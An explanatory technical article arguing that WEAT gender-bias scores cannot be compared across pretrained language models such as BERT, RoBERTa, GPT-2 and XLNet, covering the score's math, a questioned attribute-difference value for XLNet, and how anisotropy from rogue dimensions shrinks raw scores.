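# Why WEAT gender-bias scores cannot be compared across BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, XLNet and other pretrained language models

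## What WEAT measures and what a comparison between models assumes

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for stereotyped associations in the lists of numbers that computers use to represent words. For gender, it measures whether, for example, mathematics words lie closer to male words than arts words do. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) introduced the test and used it to show that word representations computed from ordinary web pages carry many of the associations that psychologists measure in people.

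Many papers have treated a higher WEAT score as evidence that one language model is more biased than another, for example when one scores 1.2 and the other 0.6. Whether this comparison is valid depends on how the score is computed and what kind of scale it uses.

### Word vectors, static and contextual

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that gives a word a position in an abstract space. Caliskan and colleagues used an existing set called GloVe, which has 2.2 million entries of 300 numbers each. Its makers counted which words appear near each other in 840 billion words of web text and compressed the counts into vectors, so words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

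The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Because of the division, only the vectors' directions affect the result, not their lengths.

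GloVe vectors are static, meaning that each word has one vector, which all its senses share. This was a problem for Caliskan and colleagues in a related test on first names, because some names, such as Will, are also common words. They dropped the 20% of names whose vectors were least typical of names.

A contextual vector, by contrast, changes with the sentence around the word. *Nurse* gets different vectors in "the nurse on the ward" and "nurse a grudge", and the model computes a new one at each layer. Because a contextual model has no single vector for *nurse*, anyone running WEAT on it must first choose which layer to use, which sentences to place the words in, and how to combine the fragments into which the model splits rarer words.

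Four contextual models come up often in this debate, all from 2018 and 2019 and all small by present standards. Google released BERT in October 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random, blanked out most of them and trained the network to recover them from the context on both sides. RoBERTa, from Facebook AI, is essentially BERT with better training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained it for longer on about ten times as much text, and dropped a side task in which BERT was trained to predict whether one passage followed another.

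GPT-2, by contrast, was trained only to predict the next word in 40GB of internet text (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019), so its vector for a word reflects that word and the words to its left. XLNet also predicts words one after another, but Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, varied the order of prediction during training while keeping the sentence in its natural order. This way, the model learns to use words on both sides of each position.

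### The raw association score

WEAT needs four sets of words. Two of them, X and Y, hold the target words, which are the words under test for bias. The other two, A and B, hold the attribute words, which define the groups; here A is male and B is female. Each target word w gets a raw association score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

A positive s means the word is closer on average to the male words, and a negative s means it is closer on average to the female words.

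For example, in two dimensions, let he = (1, 0), she = (0, 1), engineer = (0.8, 0.6) and nurse = (0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product. Engineer has a cosine of 0.8 with he and 0.6 with she, so s = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. For nurse the two cosines are swapped, so s = −0.2. If the engineer vector is doubled in length to (1.6, 1.2), its s is still 0.2.

Subtracting she from he gives (1, −1), and the dot product of that vector with engineer is again 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a page of software documentation, extends this calculation to whole sets of attribute words. If every vector has length 1, s is the dot product of the target word's vector with the attribute difference, which is the mean male vector minus the mean female vector. This difference is "normalised" in the sense that each attribute vector has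 length 1 before averaging. All the gender information in s comes from this difference, and its length sets the range of s, which therefore varies by model.

### The effect size and the p-value

A single word proves little. In the first draft of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, remarked that a programmer vector closer to man than to woman "suggests (but is far from conclusive of)" a stereotype, because most words have several meanings and any one pair is noisy. Hence the sets, and hence a second quantity that summarises them, the effect size:

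d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

So d is the number of standard deviations separating the two groups of target words. If X holds the maths words and Y the arts words, a positive d means that maths leans further towards the male words than arts does. d can be positive even if both groups lean male or both lean female. The engineer and nurse example is too small to illustrate d, because with one word in each group, any two words with different scores give the same effect size.

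The p-value comes from a permutation test. Call the test statistic S, the sum of s over X minus the sum of s over Y. Then pool the target words, split them into two equal halves Xᵢ and Yᵢ in every possible way, and count how often a random split beats the real one:

p = Pr[ S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B) ]

If the split into maths and arts means nothing to the vectors, plenty of arbitrary splits will produce a statistic just as large. (The prose of the 2017 paper speaks of permuting the attribute words, but its formula permutes the target words.)

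With eight words on each side there are 12,870 splits, few enough to check them all. Caliskan and colleagues instead drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the results and took p from its tail. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, found that their data did not always follow a normal curve. According to their supplementary materials, they used an exact count wherever there were 100,000 splits or fewer, with ties counted against the finding. Both teams compute the standard deviation in d with the "unbiased" formula, which divides by n − 1 rather than n. For 16 target words this makes d about 3% smaller than dividing by n would. The difference hardly matters within one study, but the formula is one more thing to check before comparing two papers' numbers.

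### The three gender tests

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people sort words against the clock. Faster sorting counts as a sign that two ideas are associated in the mind. Three of their ten tests concern gender, and each word set in those three has eight words. They ran all ten tests on GloVe and then on word2vec, a different set of static vectors made from about 100 billion words of Google News.

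| Test | Target words | Attribute words | GloVe: d (p) | word2vec: d (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career/family | 8 male names, 8 female names | 8 career words, 8 family words | 1.81 (0.001) | 1.89 (0.0001) |
| Maths/arts | 8 maths words, 8 arts words | 8 male terms, 8 female terms | 1.06 (0.018) | 0.97 (0.027) |
| Science/arts | 8 science words, 8 arts words | 8 male terms, 8 female terms | 1.24 (0.01) | 1.24 (0.01) |

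The career/family test swaps the roles of targets and attributes used in the neighbouring tests. Its targets are male names (John, Paul and Mike) and female names (Amy, Joan and Lisa), and its attributes are words such as *salary*, *office*, *wedding* and *parents*. Here s measures how much more closely a name is associated with career than with family, and a positive d means that this difference is greater for male names than for female names.

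In the maths/arts test, one set of targets contains words like *algebra* and *geometry*, and the other contains words like *poetry* and *dance*. The attributes are *male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his, son* and their female counterparts. The science/arts test adds a few proper names to the targets (Einstein and NASA for science, Shakespeare for arts) and uses more family terms as attributes, such as *uncle* and *grandmother*.

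### From detecting a bias to measuring its size

WEAT was designed to answer a yes-or-no question about one set of vectors. The null hypothesis is that the two groups of target words do not differ in how they relate to the two groups of attribute words, and a small p-value is a reason to reject it. Caliskan and colleagues acknowledged that similarities between word vectors "lack any intuitive interpretation", but argued that their findings did not depend on giving the distances a meaning. They also warned against comparing WEAT effect sizes with those from the human experiments, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words and not people. The human experiments report d values of 0.72, 0.82 and 1.47 for the three gender tests, but a d of 1.81 in GloVe does not make GloVe more prejudiced than the public. The paper reports the word2vec figures as a replication and draws no conclusion about which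 of the two sets of vectors is more biased.

May and colleagues extended WEAT to whole sentences as the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), inserting each word into bland templates such as "This is [word]." They applied it to seven systems, including BERT, GPT (the predecessor of GPT-2) and ELMo, an earlier contextual model. To get one vector per sentence, they used the top-layer vector of the last word for GPT and the top-layer vector of a special marker at the start of every input for BERT.

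The paper lists the effect sizes in one table, with a column for each model. On the career/family test with single words, GloVe scores 1.81, GPT 0.22, BERT 0.21 and ELMo −0.45. The methods section states that, controlling for significance, "a larger effect size reflects a more severe bias". According to the conclusion, the newer models look less biased at face value than the older ones.

In the same conclusion, May and colleagues caution strongly against treating the average significant effect size, or the number of significant results, as an absolute measure of bias. They also point out that the test can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* that WEAT can confirm that a model contains a stereotype but cannot prove that it doesn't.

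According to *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), researchers first used WEAT to prove that bias was present. Later they widely used it to compare models and to check whether "debiasing" (changing a model to remove its bias) had worked.

*Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) states the later view: "The amount of bias is given by the effect size". Its formula divides by the spread over the attribute words, while the original d divides by the spread over the target words, so taken literally it defines a different quantity, also called d. *MABEL* (2022), another debiasing paper, reports its effect sizes alongside those of ordinary pretrained BERT. Studies like these use the drop in d as the evidence that debiasing worked.

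### Four claims a comparison can make

"Model 1 scores higher than model 2" can support claims of very different strength. We can use the GloVe and word2vec columns in the table above as an example.

The most modest claim is that two models lean in the same direction. GloVe and word2vec both give a positive d on all three gender tests, so in both of them maths words lean further towards the male words than arts words do. This claim assumes only that zero means the same thing in each model, namely no difference between the two groups of target words. It would still hold if either model's scores were multiplied by a positive number. However, the scores must be distinguishable from noise. On a test of young and old people's names, GloVe gives 1.21 and word2vec gives −0.08, but the word2vec score has a p-value of 0.57, so it is not good evidence that the direction reverses.

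A claim that two models show equally significant bias means that both pass the permutation test. Each model's p-value comes from reshuffling its own scores, so the models don't need a common unit. They do need the same test with the same number of items, because p depends on the number of items as well as the strength of the association. In May and colleagues' GloVe results, the maths/arts test has a p-value of 0.016 on single words and 0.00001 on the sentence version, which uses the same word vectors but puts each word in several templates. If one model has p = 0.04 and another has p = 0.06, only the first is significant at the 0.05 level, but the difference between them may not be significant.

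Within a single model, a higher s means that a word leans further towards the male side. Ranking models by bias also requires their scales to match, so that 0.9 in one model stands for a stronger association than 0.7 in another. A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer will both rank the days of a week correctly from coldest to hottest, but a reading of 30 on the first is hotter than a reading of 50 on the second.

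Schröder and colleagues formalize part of this as a condition. They call a score magnitude-comparable if its largest and smallest possible values do not depend on the attribute vectors, which each model places differently. They present this as necessary for saying that one model is more or less biased than another, but leave open whether it is sufficient. The condition also applies to debiasing studies, which in effect compare two models, one before treatment and one after. A ranking also holds only for the test that produced it. For example, word2vec ranks ahead of GloVe on career/family, GloVe ranks ahead on maths/arts, and they tie on science/arts.

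Saying that one model is "twice as biased" as another is the most demanding claim. It requires a shared scale, a zero that marks the true absence of bias, and steps that represent equal amounts of bias. This is a problem even in the toy example, where a unit vector with s = 0.7 sits about 30 degrees from the midline between he and she, while one with s = 1.4 sits about 82 degrees from it. The score doubles but the angle nearly triples, and nothing in the definition of WEAT determines which of the two is the amount of bias.

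Ratios of d give even stranger results. Dividing the scores that May and colleagues report for career/family would make GloVe almost nine times as biased as BERT and minus four times as biased as ELMo. On the maths/arts test GloVe scores 1.06, and d cannot exceed 2, so no model could be twice as biased as GloVe.

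## Gender attribute differences in ten pretrained models

Raw association scores (s) can be meaningfully compared between models only if s has the same possible range in each. Schröder and colleagues (2024) prove that it doesn't, because the largest possible s depends on where the gender words lie in a model's embedding space. They also report this maximum for ten pretrained models, with values that differ by a factor of 26. The proof is sound, but one of the ten reported values is larger than the formula allows.

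### The condition for comparability

Write b(T, A) for any bias score, where T is a set of target vectors and A stands for the attribute sets (here the male and the female words). In symbols, the condition of magnitude-comparability that Schröder and colleagues set is, for a fixed number of targets,

max over T of b(T, A) = b_max, for every A

min over T of b(T, A) = b_min, for every A

A score is magnitude-comparable if its highest and lowest possible values, taken over all sets of target vectors, are the same for every choice of attribute vectors. The definition explicitly includes the case of a single target, which is the one that matters for s.

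The targets can be any vectors, including ones that belong to no real word, so b_max is an upper bound that scores for actual job titles may never come near. "For every A" applies both when the same gender words have different vectors in two models and when two researchers test one model with different lists of gender words.

The condition is meant to ensure that the size of a score reflects semantic bias and no other structural property of the embedding space (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2022, *The SAME Score*).

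### Why the raw score fails the condition

The proof that s fails (Theorem 1 in the 2024 paper) takes a few lines of algebra. Start with the cosine between a target t and one male word a. Dividing a vector by its length gives a vector of length 1 that points the same way, so the cosine is a dot product of two such vectors:

cos(t, a) = (t / ‖t‖) · (a / ‖a‖)

Now average over all the male words. The factor t / ‖t‖ is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum:

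mean of cos(t, a) over A = (t / ‖t‖) · â, where â = mean of a / ‖a‖ over A

The female words give a vector b̂ in the same way. Subtracting the female average from the male one gives s:

s(t, A, B) = (t / ‖t‖) · (â − b̂)

The vector â − b̂ is the normalised attribute difference. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Since t / ‖t‖ has length 1, this leaves:

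s(t, A, B) = cos(t, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖

The cosine depends on the target word and measures how closely the word's vector aligns with the female-to-male direction. The length ‖â − b̂‖ is the same for every target word in a model. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, s must lie between −‖â − b̂‖ and +‖â − b̂‖. If the gender words' vectors change from one model to another, these limits generally change too, so the magnitude of s is not comparable across models.

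The formula holds in the earlier toy example. With he = (1, 0) and she = (0, 1), the attribute difference is (1, −1), which has length 1.414. Engineer, at (0.8, 0.6), has a cosine of 0.141 with that difference, and multiplying 0.141 by 1.414 gives s = 0.2, as before.

In their 2021 draft, Schröder and colleagues proved the theorem differently, using one word per gender. They wrote the absolute value of s as |cos α − cos(θ − α)|, where θ is the angle between *he* and *she* and α is the angle between *she* and the target, and observed that its maximum depends on θ. That maximum is 2 sin(θ/2), which is 1.41 when *he* and *she* are at right angles, 1.00 at 60 degrees, and 0.35 at 20 degrees. This version of the proof uses only the angles between the vectors, not their lengths.

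### One cosine, two scores

Suppose WEAT is run on two imaginary models, P and Q, with one word per gender, *he* and *she*. The two words are 60 degrees apart in P and 20 degrees apart in Q, so the maximum s is 1.00 in P and 0.35 in Q. If *engineer* has a cosine of 0.3 with the attribute difference in both models, its s is 0.30 in P and 0.10 in Q. P's score is almost three times Q's, even though the word points towards the male side to the same degree in both.

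Raw scores can even reverse the ranking. If the cosine in Q rises to 0.6, *engineer* aligns with the male direction twice as closely in Q as in P. But its s in Q is still only 0.21, so P would look more biased in a table of raw scores.

The ceiling only multiplies a model's scores by a positive number, so rankings within one model and comparisons of sign between models remain valid. But Theorem 1 undermines the claim that *engineer* leans more towards the male side in one model than in another.

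One might object that the gap between *he* and *she* is part of the bias, so a score should include it. Schröder and colleagues point out in the 2021 draft that some software uses cosine similarity directly, for example to cluster documents or measure text similarity. If a program ranks CVs by their cosine with a search phrase, a gap of 0.30 between male and female phrasings looks worse than a gap of 0.10, whatever the ceiling is.

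How much a gap of 0.10 matters depends on the model's other similarities. It can reorder a whole list if most CVs have similarities between 0.90 and 0.95, but may hardly matter if they range from 0 to 0.8. So even for this use, the raw s has to be compared with other values from the same model.

### What the length depends on when there are many word pairs

With one word per gender, the length of the normalised attribute difference, â − b̂, depends only on the angle between the two word vectors. With 25 pairs, it also depends on whether the pair differences point the same way. When the two lists match up word for word, â − b̂ is the average of the 25 pair differences (he minus she, man minus woman, and so on), each calculated from vectors of length 1. This average is as long as a typical pair difference if they all point the same way, and shorter if they don't, because they partly cancel.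 If all 25 differences have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the average is one fifth as long as each of them.

The ceiling can therefore be low either because the model places male and female words close together or because it separates each male-female pair clearly but in a different direction.

In the 2024 paper, Schröder and colleagues found evidence of this disagreement in BERT-base, where the directions of 25 gender pairs had very low correlations with one another. Two pairs differed greatly from all the rest. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a direction that mostly reflected those two pairs. Without them, the resulting direction matched the other 23 pairs better.

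That experiment tested Direct Bias, an older score that relies on principal component analysis, but the disagreement between pairs also matters for s. Adding or dropping a few pairs can change the length of the attribute difference, which changes the ceiling on s. Two studies of the same BERT model may therefore report raw scores on different scales if they use different gender lists.

### The measurements

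Schröder and colleagues tested ten pretrained models from Hugging Face, using 25 attribute words per gender, in pairs such as *man* and *woman*. For each model they report one number, ‖â − b̂‖, which they calculate without target words. It is meant to show how large s could get, not how biased any job title is.

| Name on Hugging Face | Description | Reported length |
|---|---|---|
| distilroberta-base | Compressed version of RoBERTa | 0.198 |
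| roberta-base | RoBERTa, smaller size | 0.235 |
| distilbert-base-uncased | Compressed version of BERT | 0.433 |
| electra-base-generator | The part of ELECTRA that fills in blanked-out words | 0.518 |
| bert-base-uncased | BERT, smaller size | 0.568 |
| openai-gpt | GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2 | 0.728 |
| gpt2 | GPT-2, smallest size | 0.842 |
| albert-base-v2 | ALBERT, a BERT variant that reuses the same weights in every layer | 1.123 |
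| bert-large-uncased | BERT, larger size | 1.123 |
| xlnet-base-cased | XLNet, smaller size | 5.206 |

If these numbers are accurate, raw scores would be useless for ranking models. A word with a cosine of 0.3 would score 0.06 in DistilRoBERTa, 0.17 in BERT-base and 1.56 in XLNet. RoBERTa-base would have less than half the range of BERT-base, and the ranges of the two BERT sizes would differ by a factor of two.

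Schröder and colleagues point to the two extremes, 0.198 and 5.206, and conclude that the size of individual words' scores cannot be compared across models when the gaps are this wide.

### Why 5.206 cannot be right

The normalised attribute difference has a maximum length, and 5.206 is well above it. Each attribute vector has length 1 after normalising. An average of vectors can't be longer than the average of their lengths, so neither â nor b̂ can be longer than 1. It follows that:

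‖â − b̂‖ ≤ ‖â‖ + ‖b̂‖ ≤ 2

The difference would reach 2 only if all of a model's male words pointed in one direction and all its female words pointed in exactly the opposite direction.

The definition of s gives the same limit. This score is one average of cosines minus another, and every cosine lies between −1 and 1, so s must lie between −2 and 2. XLNet's maximum therefore cannot be 5.206, because a target vector pointing along the attribute difference would then have an s of 5.206.

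So the XLNet figure isn't the quantity in Theorem 1, even though the table uses the same symbol for both. The most likely explanation is that Schröder and colleagues averaged the vectors without first scaling each to length 1. This would give the unnormalised attribute difference, which has no upper limit because it grows with the vectors' lengths. For it to reach 5.206, the 50 attribute vectors would need an average length of at least 2.6, which is easy to believe of XLNet because one of its coordinates takes very large values.

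Other mistakes, such as adding up the 25 pairs instead of averaging them, could also produce an impossible number. A misprint seems less likely because the figure appears in both the table and the text, and Schröder and colleagues give the same figure in the preprint. Still, one early error could have been copied into all of these places.

The other nine values are all below 2, but they may also be unnormalised, since an unnormalised difference can be below 2 when the vectors are short or the pairs cancel out. If one script produced the whole column, which seems probable, the same doubt applies to every row.

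BERT-large and ALBERT have the same value to three decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The XLNet model is "xlnet-base-uncased" in the text but "xlnet-base-cased" in the table.

### What the paper and the code leave open

Knowing how the team extracted and scaled the vectors would be the simplest way to settle the question, but the published paper omits these details. It names the models and gives the number of attribute words, but doesn't specify the layer, any surrounding sentences, or the method for combining word pieces. The proof of Theorem 1 clearly divides each attribute vector by its length, but the description of the experiment doesn't mention scaling. The preprint has the same gaps.

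The group also publishes a software package, HammerLabML's *EmbeddingBiasScores*. According to its README, the example notebooks load Hugging Face models through a separate library. The README doesn't specify a layer, an averaging method or a scaling step either.

The group's other papers suggest how the scaling step could have been left out. Both the 2021 draft and *The SAME Score* introduce a formula with the assumption that every attribute vector already has length 1, which leaves the scaling to whoever prepares the vectors. A script that skips it will still run and will return a plausible-looking number for most models. Schröder and colleagues themselves notice a similar ambiguity in another team's extension of WEAT, saying it is unclear whether the formula is meant for vectors of length 1.

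This is only a guess about the cause, and the published descriptions don't settle it. To test it, someone would have to rerun the ten models and report both the normalised and the unnormalised difference.

Anyone doing the rerun would also need to state how they extracted the vectors. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues note in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?* that bias measurements change depending on whether a sentence's vector comes from BERT's special opening marker or from an average over all the word pieces. Even a corrected table would therefore describe the ten models only under the procedure used.

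### Why vector length alone does not change WEAT

The difference between the two versions matters because WEAT ignores vector length. Suppose we multiply every vector in a model by ten. The dot product in each cosine becomes 100 times larger, and so does the product of the two lengths below it:

cos(10t, 10a) = 100 (t · a) / (100 ‖t‖ ‖a‖) = cos(t, a)

Multiplying every word vector by ten does not change the cosines, s, d, the p-value or the normalised attribute difference, but it makes the unnormalised difference ten times longer. In the toy example, he = (10, 0) and she = (0, 10) have an unnormalised difference of length 14.14 instead of 1.414, and *engineer* still has an s of 0.2.

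A model with a longer unnormalised difference can therefore have a narrower range of s. If the gender vectors have length 1 in model P and length 15 in model Q, the unnormalised difference is 1.00 in P and 5.21 in Q, which is very close to the figure for XLNet. The range of s is only about a third as wide in Q as in P, even though Q's difference is about five times as long, because *he* and *she* are only 20 degrees apart in Q.

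There is also no simple way to convert the published values to normalised ones. If all the gender vectors in a model had the same length, dividing by that length would give the normalised difference. When their lengths vary, longer vectors count for more in the average and can change its direction. For example, two male vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3) have an unnormalised mean of (0.5, 1.5), which points mostly along the second axis. After normalising, the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which points halfway between the two axes.

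The lengths of the target vectors may matter little within a single model. In *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, Schröder and colleagues compared Direct Bias, which ignores the length of the target vector, with RIPA, a closely related score that keeps it. In retrained copies of BERT-base, the two scores had a correlation of 0.97 for gender. This result can't be assumed to hold across different models, because XLNet and RoBERTa need not produce vectors of similar length.

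### How much the ranges really differ

Theorem 1 follows from the definition of s, so it holds regardless of the values in the table. The table doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much the ranges differ between these ten models. They differ by a factor of 26 between XLNet and DistilRoBERTa, or 5.7 if we leave XLNet out, but the true spread could be smaller or larger. Normalised differences can't exceed 2, but they can be very close to zero, so their ratio has no upper limit.

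The 2021 draft contains some indirect evidence, though only for copies of one model. Schröder and colleagues trained BERT-base further on sentences that paired 258 occupations with male or female pronouns in chosen proportions. They made 66 sets of proportions and trained five copies of BERT on each, for 330 models in total. Because the five copies in each group learned from the same proportions, a robust score should vary across occupations by about the same amount in all five.

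For each copy, the team calculated the standard deviation of s over the occupations. Within a group, these standard deviations differed by 15.0% on average. Dividing s by the length of the attribute difference reduced this figure to 12.1%. As a baseline, the team measured the probabilities that the models gave to male and female pronouns in a blanked-out slot, and these varied by 9.6%.

Dividing by the length removes the ceiling and changes nothing else, so the fall from 15.0% to 12.1% suggests that the ceilings varied, even between copies of BERT trained on the same proportions. However, most of the disagreement remained. The experiment also can't show how far apart BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet are, since they differ in much more than a short round of extra training.

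In *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, Schröder and colleagues again trained groups of five BERT copies on the same gender proportions, but this time compared the raw scores of individual words, using the sentence version of WEAT. The average relative difference between copies was 1.358, against 0.291 for the models' own pronoun probabilities. The researchers attribute the large figure to the scores being low in general, since a small change in a number near zero is a large relative change. But the scores also frequently changed sign from one copy to the next. Differences in the ceiling can't explain this, because multiplying a cosine by a positive length doesn't change its sign. Putting the scores on a common range would therefore not have made the copies agree.

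## Single dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet

In some language models, nearly all word vectors point in almost the same direction, so any two words have a cosine close to 1. The raw association score s, which measures the difference between a word's cosine with male words and its cosine with female words, can then only be small. How closely the vectors align differs widely between BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In each model's layers with the closest alignment, one to three of the 768 coordinates cause most of it.

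### Anisotropy

If a model's vectors were spread evenly in all directions, randomly chosen words would have an average cosine of 0. Anisotropy is the departure from this even spread. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured it in each layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 as the mean cosine between words drawn at random from different sentences.

The average cosine similarity was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, the last layer. This means the vectors lie in a narrow cone, which gets narrower in later layers.

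Whether a cosine is high depends on the average cosine between random words. If the vectors for one word in two different sentences have a cosine of 0.95, but random words average 0.99, the two uses of the word are less alike than unrelated words are on average. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average from the similarities measured in that layer.

The same subtraction would not change s. If *engineer* has a cosine of 0.98 with *he* and 0.96 with *she*, subtracting 0.90 from both leaves 0.08 and 0.06, and the gap is still 0.02. Anisotropy changes the scale of s, which subtracting a constant can't correct.

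### Splitting cosine into one contribution per dimension

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for the source of the crowding in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Their method uses the fact that a dot product is a sum over coordinates, so a cosine is one too. Coordinate i contributes

uᵢ vᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

to the cosine of u and v, and the contributions of all the coordinates add up to the cosine itself.

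For example, if each word in the toy example gets a third coordinate of 3, then *he* = (1, 0, 3), *she* = (0, 1, 3) and *engineer* = (0.8, 0.6, 3), and all three vectors have length √10. The cosine of *engineer* and *he* is 0.98, to which the first coordinate contributes 0.08, the second 0 and the third 0.90. The third coordinate is the same for every word, so it carries no information about gender, but it supplies 92% of the cosine.

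Timkey and van Schijndel ran random English Wikipedia articles, about 85,000 tokens (words and word pieces) in all, through each model in stretches of 128. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens and averaged each coordinate's contribution over the pairs. All four models have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. These are the results for the two most anisotropic layers of each model:

| Model | Layer | Anisotropy | Share from the top dimension | Second | Third |
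|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 7 | 0.705 | 72.6% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| XLNet | 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In XLNet's layer 11, the average cosine similarity between random tokens is 0.981, and a single coordinate accounts for 99.6% of it. BERT also has one dominant coordinate, RoBERTa has two, and GPT-2 has three that contribute almost equally in layer 11. In the static vectors of word2vec and GloVe, the average cosine similarity is 0.13 or less, and no coordinate accounts for more than about a tenth of it.

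Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. When they deleted the five largest contributors, anisotropy fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. They concluded that anisotropy comes from a few coordinates whose values lie far from zero and isn't a property of the whole space. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the other 767 average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

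### How a shared component shrinks s

A short calculation gives the effect on WEAT in an idealised case. Suppose every word vector v is the sum of two parts, v = c + u. The part c is the same for all words, and u is the word's own part, at right angles to c. Suppose also that all the u parts have the same length. The cosine of two words is then

cos(v, v′) = (‖c‖² + u · u′) / (‖c‖² + ‖u‖²)

Let α be the fraction of each vector's squared length that comes from the shared part, α = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖u‖²). The formula becomes

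cos(v, v′) = α + (1 − α) cos(u, u′)

If the u parts of random words have an average cosine of 0, then α is the mean cosine of random words, which is the anisotropy. In s, α appears once in the male average and once in the female average, so it cancels. The factor 1 − α stays:

s = (1 − α) × (s calculated from the u parts alone)

In the three-coordinate example, *engineer* has a cosine of 0.98 with *he* and 0.96 with *she*, so its s is 0.02, down from 0.2 before the third coordinate was added. Here α is 9/10, so s falls to 1 − α, or 1/10, of its earlier value. The first two coordinates, which hold all the information about gender, are unchanged.

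The effect size d does not change, as an example with two words per group shows. The first group contains *engineer* and *plumber*, with *plumber* at (0.96, 0.28). The second contains *nurse* and *teacher*, with *teacher* exactly halfway between *he* and *she*. In two dimensions, the scores are 0.2 and 0.68 for the first group and −0.2 and 0 for the second. The difference in means is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.377, so d = 1.43. Giving every word a third coordinate of 3 divides all four scores by ten, so d = 0.054 / 0.0377, which is still 1.43. The permutation test also gives the same p-value, because dividing every score by ten leaves the order of the random splits unchanged.

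The shrinkage affects both factors in the formula from Schröder and colleagues, the target's cosine with the normalised attribute difference and the length of that difference. Each is multiplied by the square root of 1 − α. In the example, the length falls from 1.414 to 0.447 and *engineer*'s cosine with the difference falls from 0.141 to 0.045. Dividing s by the length therefore corrects for only one of the two factors, and a hundredfold shrinkage in s would still be tenfold after the division.

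Applied to the most anisotropic layer of each model, the formula gives the following scores for a word whose own part, without the shared component, would score 0.2:

| Model | Layer | α | 1 − α | Resulting s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.099 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 0.255 | 0.051 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 0.115 | 0.023 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The same gender content would score about 26 times higher in BERT than in XLNet, and still about 5 times higher after dividing by the length of the attribute difference. The ten published attribute differences also span a factor of 26, but this is a coincidence, and XLNet has the largest of them.

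The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of model. XLNet's anisotropy is only 0.022 in layer 1, so by the same formula a word could score about 50 times as high there as in layer 11. In the final layers, the anisotropy is 0.370 for BERT, 0.745 for RoBERTa, 0.884 for XLNet and 0.885 for GPT-2. If final layers were compared, GPT-2 and XLNet would have about the same scores, and BERT's would be five to six times as high.

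These factors assume that the shared part is identical for every word, that the remaining parts are equally long, and that the cosines between those remaining parts average 0. Timkey and van Schijndel measured anisotropy on random Wikipedia tokens, and the vectors for the 30 or so words in a gender test may be more or less similar in direction than the vectors for those tokens. The factors therefore indicate how far anisotropy alone could stretch or shrink s, but dividing a published score by 1 − α would not correct it.

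### The XLNet attribute difference, recalculated

The coordinate with an average of 180 could also explain XLNet's reported attribute difference of 5.206, if that figure is an unnormalised difference and the vectors came from the final layer. A difference that large is impossible for vectors scaled to length 1.

The large coordinate adds 180² = 32,400 to a vector's squared length. The other 767 together add about 460, since each contributes 0.77² + 0.084² on average. A typical vector is therefore about √32,860 ≈ 181 long. Dividing the difference by this length gives

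5.206 / 181 ≈ 0.029

A word whose cosine with the attribute difference is 0.3 would then have an s of about 0.009, not 1.56. XLNet may have one of the narrowest ranges of the ten models, although it appears to have by far the widest. Its exact rank is uncertain because the other nine values may need the same correction.

The size of 5.206 fits this reading. Two unrelated final-layer vectors are about 30 apart in the 767 ordinary coordinates, and averaging 25 unrelated differences would reduce that to about 6. Paired words such as *man* and *woman* should be somewhat more alike than unrelated words, so we would expect unscaled final-layer vectors to give a value a little below 6.

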